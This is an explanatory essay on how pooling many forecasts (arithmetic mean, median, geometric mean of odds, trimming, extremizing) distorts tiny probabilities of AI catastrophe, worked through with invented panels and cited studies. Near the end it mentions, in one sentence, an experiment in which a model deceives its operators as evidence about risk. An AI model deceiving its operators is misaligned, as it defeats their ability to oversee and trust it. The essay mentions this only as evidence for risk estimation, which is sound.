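# How pooling many forecasts distorts tiny probabilities of AI catastrophe

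## What pooling does to a small probability

Forecast pooling, also called aggregation, combines several people's probabilities for an event into one. A panel of climate scientists does this when it reports a single figure for the whole group, and a statistician does it when merging the results of separate studies. The simplest method is to average the probabilities. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace this method to the statistician Mervyn Stone in 1961, or even to Laplace.

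Most published probabilities of AI catastrophe, meaning an event in which AI systems kill a large share of humanity or permanently take control from it, come from pooling many people's forecasts. The forecasters disagree by factors of a hundred or more, and many of their answers are below 1%. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, for instance, the median superforecaster (someone who had been highly accurate in earlier short-range contests) gave a 0.38% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. When answers are this small and scattered, two reasonable pooling rules can turn the same forecasts into figures that differ tenfold.

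### Odds, log odds and three simple pools

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25, or 1 to 4. For small probabilities the two are nearly equal, so 0.1% corresponds to odds of 0.001001. Log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and they spread out probabilities near zero. Going from 0.1% to 0.01% lowers the log odds by 2.3, as does going from 0.01% to 0.001%, although both changes are smaller than a tenth of a percentage point.

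Suppose n forecasters give the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, with corresponding odds o₁, o₂, …, oₙ. The three simple pools are:

- **Arithmetic mean** (linear pool): (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.
- **Median**: the middle answer once the answers stand in order, or the average of the middle two if n is even.
- **Geometric mean of odds** (logarithmic pool): multiply the odds together and take the nth root, O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), then convert back to a probability, O/(1 + O). Averaging the log odds and converting back gives the same result.

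Both means also exist in weighted versions, for cases where some forecasters deserve more trust than others. Everything below uses equal weights.

For mid-range probabilities, the choice of pooling method hardly matters. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2024) imagine three epidemiologists who put the chance that polio will be gone by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. The arithmetic mean is 50% and the geometric mean of odds is 48.9%.

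### One panel, three answers

Suppose five forecasters put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 3% and 20%. The pooled probability depends on the rule used to combine them. The arithmetic mean is 4.7%, or about one chance in 21, while the median is 0.4%, or one in 250. The log odds are roughly −9.2, −6.9, −5.5, −3.5 and −1.4, and their average of −5.3 converts back to a probability of about 0.5%, or one in 200.

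The person at 20% accounts for 4.0 of the 4.7 percentage points in the arithmetic mean, so the mean would still be 4% if the other four had all answered zero. The most sceptical forecaster has almost no influence on it. Cutting the lowest answer a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 0.0001%, moves the arithmetic mean only from 4.702% to 4.700%, but it moves the geometric mean of odds from 0.5% to 0.2%. Doubling the top answer to 40% raises the arithmetic mean to 8.7% and the geometric mean of odds only to 0.6%.

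| | Full panel | Without the 20% answer | Without the 0.01% answer | Lowest answer becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 4.7% | 0.88% | 5.9% | 4.7% |
| Median | 0.4% | 0.25% | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.50% | 0.19% | 1.3% | 0% |

One wild answer can't move the median far as long as the panel's membership stays fixed, so people often treat the median as the safe choice. But losing one member can move it a long way if the panel is small and the answers are widely spaced. When the lowest forecaster leaves, the median rises more than fourfold, a larger relative increase than in either mean.

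People disagree about whether one high answer *should* set the result. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean with a simple model. Suppose one expert has used all the available information, the others have nothing to add, and nobody can tell which expert that is. Then each answer is equally likely to be the right one to adopt, and the probability to act on is their average. The essay adds that a single unreliable source can move an average of many probabilities only by a limited amount, but can move an average of log odds without limit.

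A commenter on the essay replied with a lottery example. Nine people put the chance of winning with random numbers at one in 100 million, and a tenth says one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about one in 100, which would wrongly make lottery tickets look like a good investment. A response to the comment used nearly the same numbers to support the opposite conclusion. Ten people estimate the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine of them reason from the length of the sequence and say one in 100 million. The tenth has looked up the sequence, found it in every known variant of the Covid virus, and says one in ten.

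Both sides have a point, and we can't choose between them from the numbers alone, because the answer depends on why the high forecaster's estimate is high. The essay's claim about unreliable sources also looks weaker for tiny probabilities than it does in general. It holds when the change is measured in percentage points, but in the panel of five, a single answer of 20% makes the panel's mean more than five times the mean of the other four. For AI catastrophe, we can't look up who is right, so either reading of the person at 20% could be correct.

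### Zeros, trimming and capping

The geometric mean of odds multiplies the forecasters' odds together, so a single answer of 0% makes the pooled probability 0% whatever the other four believe. A single answer of 100% likewise makes it 100%, and the pool is undefined if a panel contains both. Dietrich and List therefore restrict geometric pooling to people who give every possibility a positive probability. Survey respondents are free to answer 0, and someone who does may only mean "too small to bother with".

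In practice, analysts replace the zeros before pooling. The Forecasting Research Institute's pooling software, described in its manual, *Utilities for Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts* (Hickman and Jacobs, 2023), replaces each zero with a low quantile of the non-zero answers, by default the 5th percentile. In a panel of five, this can raise the pooled probability when a forecaster becomes more sceptical. If the lowest forecaster switches from 0.01% to zero, the remaining answers are 0.1%, 0.4%, 3% and 20%, and their 5th percentile under the usual interpolation is about 0.145%. The software would put that number in place of the zero, and the pooled probability would rise from 0.5% to 0.85%. In a panel of several hundred, replacing one zero makes no visible difference, but replacing a large block of them still could.

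Capping is a blunter fix. The analyst sets a floor and a ceiling in advance and moves any answer outside them to the nearest limit. With a floor of 0.01%, the panel that includes a zero pools to 0.5% again. With a floor of one in a million, it pools to 0.2%, so the result depends partly on the analyst's choice of floor. A ceiling limits how much high answers can raise the arithmetic mean. Capping answers at 5% lowers the panel's mean from 4.7% to 1.7%.

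Trimming removes the extreme answers altogether. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, describes a "trimmed opinion pool", which drops some of the forecasts before averaging the rest. Hickman and Jacobs drop the top and bottom 10% by default. Ten per cent of the invented five-person panel is less than one person, so this example drops one answer from each end. That leaves 0.1%, 0.4% and 3%, with an arithmetic mean of 1.2%. The geometric mean of odds stays at 0.5%, because the two dropped answers are about equally far from the centre on the log scale.

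The manual also has two asymmetric trimmed means, which give very different results for rare events. The "highest-density" trimmed mean averages the answers in the shortest interval that holds a set share of them. Low answers sit close together on the probability scale, so the shortest interval holding four of the panel's five answers runs from 0.01% to 3%. This drops only the highest answer and gives a mean of 0.88%. The "softened" mean trims from one side to pull the result towards 50%, which for a small probability means discarding the *lowest* answers. Dropping the panel's lowest answer gives a mean of 5.9%. Hickman and Jacobs note that this method does well when the crowd includes overconfident forecasters.

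So an analyst who says only that the mean is "trimmed" could be reporting 0.88%, 1.2% or 5.9%. Trimming limits the damage from one careless answer, but it removes extreme answers whether they are careless or informed. If the forecaster at 20% resembles the person who looked up the virus, trimming discards the best evidence in the panel.

### Two standards of distortion

To call a pooled figure distorted is to say that it departs from something, and there are two candidates for the something.

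Forecasts are calibrated if, in the long run, events given a probability of p happen in a fraction p of cases. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that any non-trivial weighted average of two or more distinct, calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated.

An example with 1,100 cases and 11 events shows why. Ann knows only the overall rate and says 1% every time. Ben can sort the cases, and he says 0.1% for 1,000 of them, where one event occurs, and 10% for the other 100, where ten occur. Both are perfectly calibrated, but averaging pulls Ben's better-informed forecasts toward the overall rate. The arithmetic mean is 0.55% for the low-risk cases, more than five times too high, and 5.5% for the high-risk ones, a little over half of what it should be. The geometric mean of odds also distorts both forecasts. It gives about 0.32% and 3.2%, which is more accurate than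 the arithmetic mean for the low-risk cases but less accurate for the high-risk ones.

This result applies to calibrated forecasters, and real ones may not be calibrated. *Forecast combinations* reports Hora's (2004) finding that linear pooling can improve on the individuals' calibration when they tend to be overconfident, because the pooled forecast is less confident, which offsets their overconfidence.

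Calibration doesn't measure how finely a forecaster tells cases apart. Ann's constant 1%, for example, is calibrated but not very useful. Researchers therefore also grade forecasts with proper scoring rules, which give forecasters the best expected score when they state their true beliefs. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. Both can be written as penalties, so that lower is better. A single outcome reveals little about forecasts of rare events. If no catastrophe occurs, the Brier penalty is about 0.00002 for the panel's geometric pool and 0.002 for its arithmetic mean, both close to the perfect score of zero. If one does occur, the logarithmic penalties are 5.3 and 3.1. Testing the frequency standard takes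 many questions of similar rarity, and since AI catastrophe doesn't provide them, any such test has to use questions about other subjects.

The other standard is the probability that someone with all the forecasters' evidence would assign. It makes sense for an event that can happen only once. Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Geometric Pooling* illustrates it with a coin tossed twice. Two people both start by assigning a probability of one third to two heads, one third to two tails, and one sixth to each mixed sequence. The first person sees that toss one is heads, and the second sees that toss two is tails. Each now gives "heads, then tails" a probability of one third, but anyone who knew what both had seen would be certain of it.

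The arithmetic mean of their new beliefs leaves "heads, then tails" at one third. Geometric pooling across all four sequences gets the right answer, because each person has ruled out two sequences and only "heads, then tails" remains possible for both. But it needs each person's probabilities for all four sequences. If the two people report only their probability for "heads, then tails", which is one third for each, all three simple pools return one third. Surveys about AI catastrophe usually collect this kind of number, one yes-or-no probability per person without the evidence behind it. Favouring the geometric mean because it combines evidence well in coin examples is therefore risky.

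Dietrich and List distinguish pooling meant to find the truth from pooling meant to represent a group's members fairly. If the panel's 4.7% is only meant to give five opinions equal say, neither standard applies, and the figure is a problem only when someone reads it as an estimate of the risk.

### Errors that no average can remove

A pooled estimate can be wrong because the forecasts were wrong, because the pooling rule was unsuitable, or both. Suppose a shared habit, such as a reluctance to write down very small numbers, has made all five forecasters' odds three times what their evidence supports. Correcting for it changes their forecasts to roughly 0.003%, 0.03%, 0.13%, 1.0% and 7.7%. The geometric mean of odds falls from 0.5% to 0.17%, and the arithmetic mean from 4.7% to 1.8%. Both fall by about a factor of three, so the arithmetic mean is still about ten times the geometric mean, and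 the choice between the two rules remains open. Switching rules without correcting the forecasts would have left the shared bias in place.

For a single yes-or-no event, all three simple pools give a figure between the lowest and highest forecasts. Elkin and Pettigrew call this property Boundedness. One of their arguments for it is empirical. A group's forecasts often fall on both sides of the truth, so a figure within their range has a good chance of being close. This argument fails when the forecasters share a bias. If the right probability were 0.001%, every bounded pool of the original panel would be at least ten times too high. Adding five hundred forecasters with the same bias would make the pooled figure steadier without reducing the bias.

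Geometric pooling can produce a probability outside the range of the individual forecasts when a question has three or more possible outcomes. In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, two people both give a 50% chance of no rain but disagree about whether any rain will be heavy or light. Pooling across all three outcomes gives a 52% probability of no rain. *Average probabilities, not log odds* points out that if each outcome is pooled separately, the results need not add up to 100%. A survey that asks only about extinction and one that also asks about lesser catastrophes could therefore produce different geometric pools for extinction from the same set of opinions. The difference would come from the design of the questionnaire and would not correct any bias.

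Sometimes a pooled probability seems to belong outside the range of the individual forecasts. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a doctor who is 97% confident of a drug dosage and then learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident of the same one. The colleague's opinion should presumably make the doctor more confident. The two doctors put the chance of a wrong dosage at 3% and 4%, so the sensible joint figure may be below 3%, which no average of the two can produce. Extremizing can produce it by moving the pooled probability further from some reference point, but the forecasts alone don't determine how far to move it, or even in which direction.

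## Theory: how random error in forecasts shifts a pooled estimate

Suppose every member of a panel has the same evidence and, with enough care, would put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%. In practice, one misremembers a figure, another is in a gloomy mood, and a third can't decide between 0.05% and 0.2% and picks one. These errors have nothing to do with whether the event will happen, but when the probability is near zero, averaging the answers usually doesn't cancel them out.

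Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, give random error as the first reason why averaged forecasts end up too close to 50%. (Their second reason is that forecasters hold back because they know they lack evidence that others have.) The probability scale stops at 0% and 100%, so errors near either end have more room on one side than on the other. Ungar, Mellors and colleagues (2012), in *The Good Judgment Project*, give the example of an event that a knowledgeable person would put at 90%. Other people's answers can be at most 10 percentage points too high, but as much as 90 points too low. For an event at 0.1%, an answer can be at most 0.1 percentage points too low, but as much as 99.9 points too high.

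### The size of the shift

If the right answer is 0.1%, a forecaster who says 0.3% and another who says 0.033% are both wrong by a factor of three, in opposite directions. Their arithmetic mean is 0.167%, which is too high, because the first error adds 0.2 percentage points and the second removes only 0.067.

The general case works the same way. Let each forecaster's log odds equal the log odds of 0.1%, which are −6.9, plus a random error ε drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. Adding ε to the log odds multiplies the odds by exp(ε). For small probabilities the odds and the probability are almost equal, so each forecaster reports roughly 0.1% × exp(ε). The average of exp(ε) over a normal distribution is exp(s²/2), which is always greater than 1. In a large panel, then,

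arithmetic mean ≈ 0.1% × exp(s²/2).

The approximation fails once s is large, because it allows some answers to exceed 100%. Computing the average without the shortcut gives these results:

| Noise, s | Middle two-thirds of answers | Formula | Arithmetic mean | Median and geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06% to 0.16% | 0.113% | 0.113% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.04% to 0.27% | 0.165% | 0.164% | 0.1% |
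| 2 | 0.01% to 0.73% | 0.74% | 0.64% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.005% to 2.0% | 9.0% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

The shift grows quickly with s because s is squared in the exponent. Proportionally, it mostly affects small probabilities. Noise with s = 1 multiplies a probability of 0.1% by 1.6, but it raises 10% only to 13.4% and leaves 50% unchanged.

The median stays at 0.1% because half the forecasts are too high and half too low. The geometric mean of odds stays there because it averages the log odds, where the errors average to zero. In any one panel both figures will miss 0.1% by a little, but each is as likely to be too low as too high.

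A few people produce most of the upward shift. With s = 2, the roughly 3% of forecasters who answer about 4% or more account for half of the arithmetic mean. About seven in ten panels of ten people would contain no such answer, and their means would mostly fall below 0.64%, while a few panels would have means far above it. The result also depends on how often large errors occur. Moss (2023), in *Extremizing with the logistic model*, models the errors in log odds as logistic. Logistic errors are symmetric, like normal ones, but are very large more often. With the same standard deviation of 2, they raise the arithmetic mean to about 0.79%.

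The log odds of the five forecasts, which range from 0.01% to 20%, have a standard deviation of about 3. If all of that spread were noise around the geometric mean of 0.5%, a large panel of similar forecasters would have an arithmetic mean of about 6.5%. The gap between the five forecasters' shared belief of 0.5% and their actual mean of 4.7% would then be due entirely to random error. But the person at 20% may know something important, in which case part of the spread reflects that knowledge, so the spread shows only how large the noise could be.

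### Noise on other scales

All this assumes that the errors are symmetric in log odds. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, describe a more general recipe, which they call the measurement error framework. It assumes that every forecaster measures a true probability on some scale, with an error that averages zero, and it says the analyst should average the forecasts on that scale and convert back. This gives the geometric mean of odds if the scale is log odds, and the arithmetic mean if the scale is probability.

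The arithmetic mean is therefore the right choice for some kinds of noise. Near zero, though, only small errors can be symmetric on the probability scale, because probabilities can't be negative. Peker and Wilkening (2022), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, point out that this boundary cuts off errors and so pushes the average towards 50%. Suppose the right answer is 0.1%, the errors are normal with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and anyone whose answer would be negative writes 0 instead. About 46% of the panel then answers 0. The arithmetic mean is 0.45%, the median is still 0.1%, and the geometric mean of odds is zero.

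For some errors, the median is a worse choice than the arithmetic mean. In a 2015 paper, Marchiori, Di Guida and Erev attribute part of people's misjudgement of rare events to reliance on small samples of past experience. Imagine a hundred people who each observe twenty separate occasions on which an event has a 1% chance of happening, and who each report the frequency they saw. About 82 of them never see it happen and say 0%. Most of the rest say 5%. The arithmetic mean will be close to the true 1%, while the median and the geometric mean of odds are both zero. The errors average out on the probability scale but are very lopsided in log odds.

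Satopää and colleagues criticize every version of the measurement error framework. They find it hard to believe its assumption that all forecasters apply the same procedure to the same data and make many small mistakes. They also object to its reliance on a "true" probability, and they argue that differences in what people know, or in how they interpret it, often matter more than noise. That objection seems fair for AI catastrophe, where forecasters disagree openly about the arguments. The noise calculation still has some use, because forecasters can also be unsure whether to write 0.1% or 0.5%. But because some of a panel's spread comes from disagreement, putting all of it into the formula as s will usually overstate the effect of noise.

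Baron and colleagues suggest that the median can in principle help separate the two effects, because compression of the scale moves the mean but not the median. Noise would therefore produce a gap between the mean and the median. Such a gap is weak evidence of noise on a single question, because a well-informed minority would produce the same gap.

### Rounding, floors and careless fifties

Real survey answers contain errors that are not symmetric on any scale, most commonly from rounding. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, examined answers from a long-running American survey that asks people for the percentage chance of events such as losing a job or living to 75. Most answers were multiples of 5 or 10. About half of the respondents gave finer answers near 0 and 100 than in the middle of the scale, and only about 5% did the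 reverse. But the finer answers were ones such as 1% or 3%, and even rounding to the nearest whole percentage is far too coarse for an event with a probability of 0.1%.

If a hundred people all believe 0.1% and round to the nearest whole number, they all say 0%, and every pooling method, including the median, gives 0%. If they all say 1% instead, because 0% would wrongly mean "impossible", every method gives a result ten times too high. If sixty say 0% and forty say 1%, the result depends on the method. The arithmetic mean is 0.4% and the median is 0%. The geometric mean of odds is also 0%, or 1% if the Hickman and Jacobs software replaces the zeros, since all the other answers are 1%. Asking for "1 in N" instead of a percentage would let these people say what they believe.

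Giustinelli and colleagues treat each answer as an interval whose width depends on how coarsely that person rounds elsewhere in the survey. If someone always answers in multiples of 5, their 0% could mean anything up to 2.5%. This is a reasonable way to handle rounding, but for a risk below 1% the interval may be so wide that we learn almost nothing from the answer.

Some forecasting platforms also set a lowest permitted answer. The forecasting website Metaculus asked whether there would be no living humans on Earth in 2100. NunoSempere's *Fixed typos* (2021), a revision to a collection of published forecasts, lists a median of 1% and a mean of 8% for July 2019. The discussion under *some global catastrophic risk estimates*, an online post, suggests that 1% was the lowest answer users could give.

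If 1% was the floor, we can tell from the median only that about half of the users or more chose it. Their actual estimates could have been 0.9% or one in a million without changing the median. The floor has much less effect on the mean. If we replaced every answer of 1% with zero, the mean would fall by at most one percentage point, to 7%. The floor therefore can't explain the high mean, most of which must have come from people who gave much larger answers. A median usually limits the effect of odd answers, but not when the odd answer is the most common one. This matters for current forecasts too, because the headline "community prediction" that Metaculus' *FAQ* describes is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight.

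People may also choose the floor for reasons other than belief. The same discussion quotes a half-joking Metaculus comment that the best strategy on extinction is to give the lowest possible probability, since nobody will be around to collect points if the forecast is wrong. Another commenter replied that the incentive is tiny, with a rough estimate of about a one in 10,000 chance that the site will exist in 2100 and the user will be alive and still care about the points. The commenter concedes that the argument has more force for shorter-range questions. Errors of this kind push answers down, so we can't assume that every lopsided error near zero pushes them up.

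Answers of 50% can push pooled estimates of small probabilities up by a lot. In *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999) found an unexpected cluster of answers at 50 in surveys about relatively unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. They traced it to questions that let people write any number, and it vanished when respondents had an explicit scale to mark. Some people probably write 50 to mean "fifty-fifty", in the sense of having no idea. To examine this, Bruine de Bruin and Carman, in *Measuring risk perceptions* (2012), asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then to say whether each answer was a good estimate or they didn't know.

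A small number of these answers can swamp an arithmetic mean. Take a panel of 1,000 people, most of whom give answers scattered around 0.1% with noise of s = 1, while the rest write 50%:

| People who answer 50% | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.164% | 0.100% | 0.100% |
| 20 | 1.16% | 0.103% | 0.115% |
| 100 | 5.1% | 0.115% | 0.199% |
| 400 | 20.1% | 0.263% | 1.56% |

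If 20 people out of a thousand carelessly answer 50%, the mean becomes seven times larger, while the median barely changes. A bigger sample doesn't help if 2% of people still answer this way. The median rises as the number of careless answers grows, since each one moves it half a place up the ranked list of forecasts, but it remains usable even with 400 of them. The geometric mean of odds does worse than the median here because 50% is also far from 0.1% in log odds.

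An analyst could delete every answer of 50%, but some people who gave it may mean it. In *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) instead estimate how many people would have answered 50% on an explicit scale, keep that many, and redistribute the excess over the other answers. They applied the method to judgments from experts on groundwater pollution, so the problem isn't confined to surveys of the general public. The method is harder to justify for AI catastrophe, because some forecasters sincerely put the risk near 50%.

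### Why the same answers look both too high and too low

The analysis so far starts from a known true probability and describes what forecasters say about it. A reader of a published forecast knows the forecast but not the true probability, and random error looks quite different from that position.

Psychologists encountered this effect as a contradiction between two bodies of research. Studies of how people revise their opinions sorted judgments by the objective probability and found them too close to the middle. Studies of calibration sorted judgments by the probability people stated and found them too extreme. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, re-analysed three studies and obtained both results from the same data by changing only the method of analysis. They then reproduced both results with a model in which random error alters people's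 true judgments before they report them.

In an invented example, one forecaster estimates the probabilities of 40,000 rare events. Half of the events have a true probability of 0.1% and half have 1%. Half of the estimates are exactly right, a quarter are ten times too high, and a quarter are ten times too low.

We can first group the answers by true probability. For events with a true probability of 0.1%, the forecaster says 0.1% in 10,000 cases, 1% in 5,000 and 0.01% in 5,000. The average answer is 0.30%, about three times the true value, so the forecaster seems to overestimate small probabilities.

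Now sort the same answers by what the forecaster said:

| Stated probability | Events | How many happen | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5,000 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 15,000 | 60 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 15,000 | 105 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 50 | 1% |

When the forecaster says 0.1%, the event happens 0.4% of the time, so the same person now seems to *underestimate* small probabilities fourfold. This happens because the 15,000 events at 0.1% include 5,000 that should have been given 1%. The 2015 blog post *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, which shares its title with the 1994 paper, explains this as a selection effect. An unusually extreme belief is probably extreme partly for good reasons and partly through error, so selecting the most extreme beliefs also selects the largest errors.

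The answers of 10% are also too extreme, even though they are closer to 50% than the true probabilities are. They are too high, because every event in the mixture has a true probability of either 0.1% or 1%. What we can infer from a noisy answer therefore depends on the range of questions it came from. If every event had a true probability of 0.1%, only the answers of 0.1% would be right.

The claim that people overestimate small probabilities can mean either that forecasts for rare events are too high on average, or that events given small probabilities happen less often than forecast. In the example only the first is true, so evidence for it is no reason to lower an individual forecaster's 0.1%. If noise is the only problem, that forecast should probably go up, towards what is typical for questions of the same kind, and another forecaster's 10% should come down.

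If thousands of people with independent errors of this kind judged each event, the arithmetic mean of their forecasts would be 0.30% for every event with a true probability of 0.1%, and 3.0% for every event with a true probability of 1%. Events with a mean forecast of 0.30% would then happen 0.1% of the time, so the mean would be too high whether we grouped events by true probability or by pooled forecast. The median would be right under both groupings. The complaint about overestimation is therefore better supported for the arithmetic mean of a large, noisy panel than for any one member's small forecast.

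Noise may not be the only problem. Budescu, Wallsten and Au (1997) developed a method for checking whether apparent overconfidence exceeds what random error would produce in perfectly calibrated people. They applied it to a new study and found that it clearly did. Marchiori and colleagues trace the opposite errors about rare events to two causes, reliance on small samples and a tendency to confuse the present task with earlier ones. If forecasters share such a bias, switching from the mean to the median would not remove it.

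## Theory: how shared and private information should change a pooled estimate

Forecasters can also disagree because they know different things, and averaging their forecasts then loses some of the group's information. Satopää and colleagues illustrate this with a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters estimate the probability that it is the two-headed one. Before any flip, that probability is 1/2. Each forecaster then sees one flip come up heads and reports 2/3.

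If the two forecasters watched the same flip, the group has seen one head, and the right joint answer is 2/3. If they watched different flips, the group has seen two heads, and the right answer is 4/5. The mean and median of their reports are 2/3 either way. No formula that uses only the two reports can be right in both cases, because the reports are the same in both.

The same problem arises with small probabilities, and the forecasters' starting point also matters. If five people with separate evidence each put an event at 1%, the probability based on all their evidence could be far below 1% or far above it, depending on whether they would have given a higher or lower number before seeing any evidence.

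### How averaging overweights the prior

What everyone would say before seeing evidence particular to the case is the prior probability, or base rate. To update it, we multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. In log odds the multiplication becomes addition:

forecaster's log odds = log odds of the prior + log of the likelihood ratio.

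Now take k forecasters who share a prior and have separate evidence. "Separate" means that, once we know whether the event happens, one person's evidence tells us nothing more about another's. Someone who had all the evidence would count the prior once and add up all k evidence terms. If we simply add the forecasters' log odds, we count the prior k times, so we have to take it out again k − 1 times:

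joint log odds = sum of the forecasters' log odds − (k − 1) × log odds of the prior.

In an example from Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, the prior is 80% (odds of 4) and two forecasters both report 8/9 (odds of 8). Each forecaster's evidence doubled the odds, so the joint odds are 4 × 2 × 2 = 16, or 94.1%. Multiplying the two reported odds gives 64, or 98.5%, which is too high because it counts the prior twice.

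Averaging the log odds errs in the other direction. In this case it gives 8/9, or 88.9%, because it counts the prior at full weight but each person's evidence at only half. With five forecasters, each one's evidence gets a fifth of the weight it should, so the prior is weighted five times too heavily relative to the evidence. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2019) describes this as double-counting the prior when there are two experts.

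Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, reach the same conclusion without assuming that forecasters have separate evidence. A calibrated forecaster who knows more gives forecasts that vary more from case to case, because the extra evidence moves them further from the base rate. A forecast that used everyone's knowledge would therefore vary at least as much as the most variable individual forecast. Satopää and Ungar prove that a weighted average of different calibrated forecasts varies less than that, and add that the median has the same weakness.

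### Extremizing away from what?

The usual remedy is to extremize, which means pushing the pooled forecast further from some reference point by a factor d. On the log odds scale,

new log odds = reference point + d × (pooled log odds − reference point).

A factor of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged. A larger factor extremizes it, and a factor between 0 and 1 anti-extremizes it by pulling it towards the reference point.

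Many authors use 50% as the reference point. Its log odds are zero, so the formula simply multiplies the pooled log odds by d. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* lists five papers that push forecasts towards the nearer of 0% and 100% in this way, the earliest from 1978, and two later papers that push them away from a prior.

Lichtendahl and colleagues wrote one of those two. They define a joint forecast as extremizing the average if it lies further from the prior than the average does, in the same direction, and as anti-extremizing it otherwise. Their example is rain in Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A forecast of 40% is more extreme than one of 30% because it is further from 10%, although it would be less extreme if measured from 50%.

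If two Phoenix forecasters start from a 10% prior chance of rain tomorrow and, with separate evidence, arrive at 30% and 40%, both must have seen signs of rain. Their odds are 3/7 and 2/3 and the prior odds are 1/9, so the joint odds are (3/7 × 2/3) ÷ (1/9) = 18/7, or 72%. The geometric mean of their odds gives only 35%. Extremizing that by a factor of 1.5 from 50% lowers it to 28%, below either forecast, even though both people had evidence *for* rain. Extremizing by the same factor from 10% raises it to 54%, which is still too low but closer to 72%.

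Satopää and Ungar make the same point with the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days. An average forecast of 30% there should move up, away from the base rate, and the common practice of pushing it away from 50%, towards zero, makes it worse. The two reference points hardly differ when the base rate is close to 50%, which may be why the practice has persisted. For an event with a base rate far below 1%, the choice of reference point determines whether extremizing raises or lowers the estimate.

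### The panel of five

The five forecasts of AI catastrophe from the earlier example were 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 3% and 20%. Their log odds average −5.30, so pooling them by the geometric mean of odds gives 0.5%.

Extremizing by a factor of 1.5 from 50% means multiplying the log-odds of −5.30 by 1.5, which gives −7.95, or a probability of about 0.035% (one in 2,800). This assumes that the panelists would have said 50% before seeing any evidence, and that the evidence then lowered their estimates to 0.5%. It also assumes that each panelist has seen only part of the evidence, so all of it together should lower the estimate further.

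Suppose the panel started with a prior of 0.1% and found evidence that pointed towards catastrophe. The prior has log odds of −6.91, and the panel's average is 1.61 above that. Multiplying this distance by 1.5 gives 2.41, and adding 2.41 to −6.91 gives −4.50, or about 1.1% (one in 91). This result is about 31 times higher than the previous one, although the forecasts and the factor are the same.

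The factor of 1.5 also assumes that the forecasters' evidence overlaps a good deal. If it doesn't overlap at all, we can work out how far each person's evidence must have moved them from 0.1% and multiply the likelihood ratios together:

| Forecast | Odds | Likelihood ratio, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 1 |
| 0.4% | 0.004 | 4 |
| 3% | 0.031 | 31 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 250 |

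The ratios multiply to about 3,100, and multiplying that by the prior odds of 0.001 gives joint odds of 3.1, or a probability of about 76%. Yet four of the five forecasters said 3% or less, and nobody said more than 20%. The calculation is equivalent to extremizing from the prior by a factor of five, the number of forecasters. It is a form of what Dietrich and List call multiplicative pooling. They argue that the choice between multiplicative and geometric pooling depends on whether people's probabilities are based on private or shared information.

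The 76% also relies on a less obvious assumption, that the evidence bears directly on whether the catastrophe happens. Chen and colleagues study forecasters whose evidence bears only on how high the risk is. A weather service measures pressure and humidity, which make rain more or less likely, but it can't observe tomorrow's rain. In another of their examples, a clinician judges whether a patient belongs to a low-risk or a high-risk group without knowing the risk in either group.

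Suppose the world is either safe, with no risk of AI catastrophe, or dangerous, with a 25% risk. An overall prior of 0.1% then means a 0.4% chance that the world is dangerous, and the panel's forecasts correspond to chances of 0.04%, 0.4%, 1.6%, 12% and 80%. If we combine the forecasts as separate pieces of evidence, the chance of a dangerous world comes to about 98%, and the probability of catastrophe is 98% of 25%, or roughly 25%. It can't go higher, because even someone who knew the world was dangerous would still say 25%. Much of the evidence about AI seems to bear only on whether the world is dangerous. For instance, an experiment in which a model deceives its operators is evidence about the danger, but it doesn't settle whether a catastrophe will happen.

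### Measuring the overlap

Real panels fall somewhere between five forecasters who each have separate evidence and five who have all seen the same evidence. Satopää and colleagues built the partial information model to cover this range.

They picture all the evidence about an event as a pool of tiny particles, some positive and some negative. The event happens if the whole pool adds up to more than zero. Each forecaster sees a share δ of the pool, adds up that share, and works out the chance that the total is positive once the unseen particles come in. The total follows a standard normal distribution, and the part a forecaster can't see is normal with variance 1 − δ. A forecaster whose own share adds up to X therefore reports

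p = Φ(X / √(1 − δ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Someone who sees almost nothing reports close to 50%, and someone who sees almost everything reports close to 0% or 100%.

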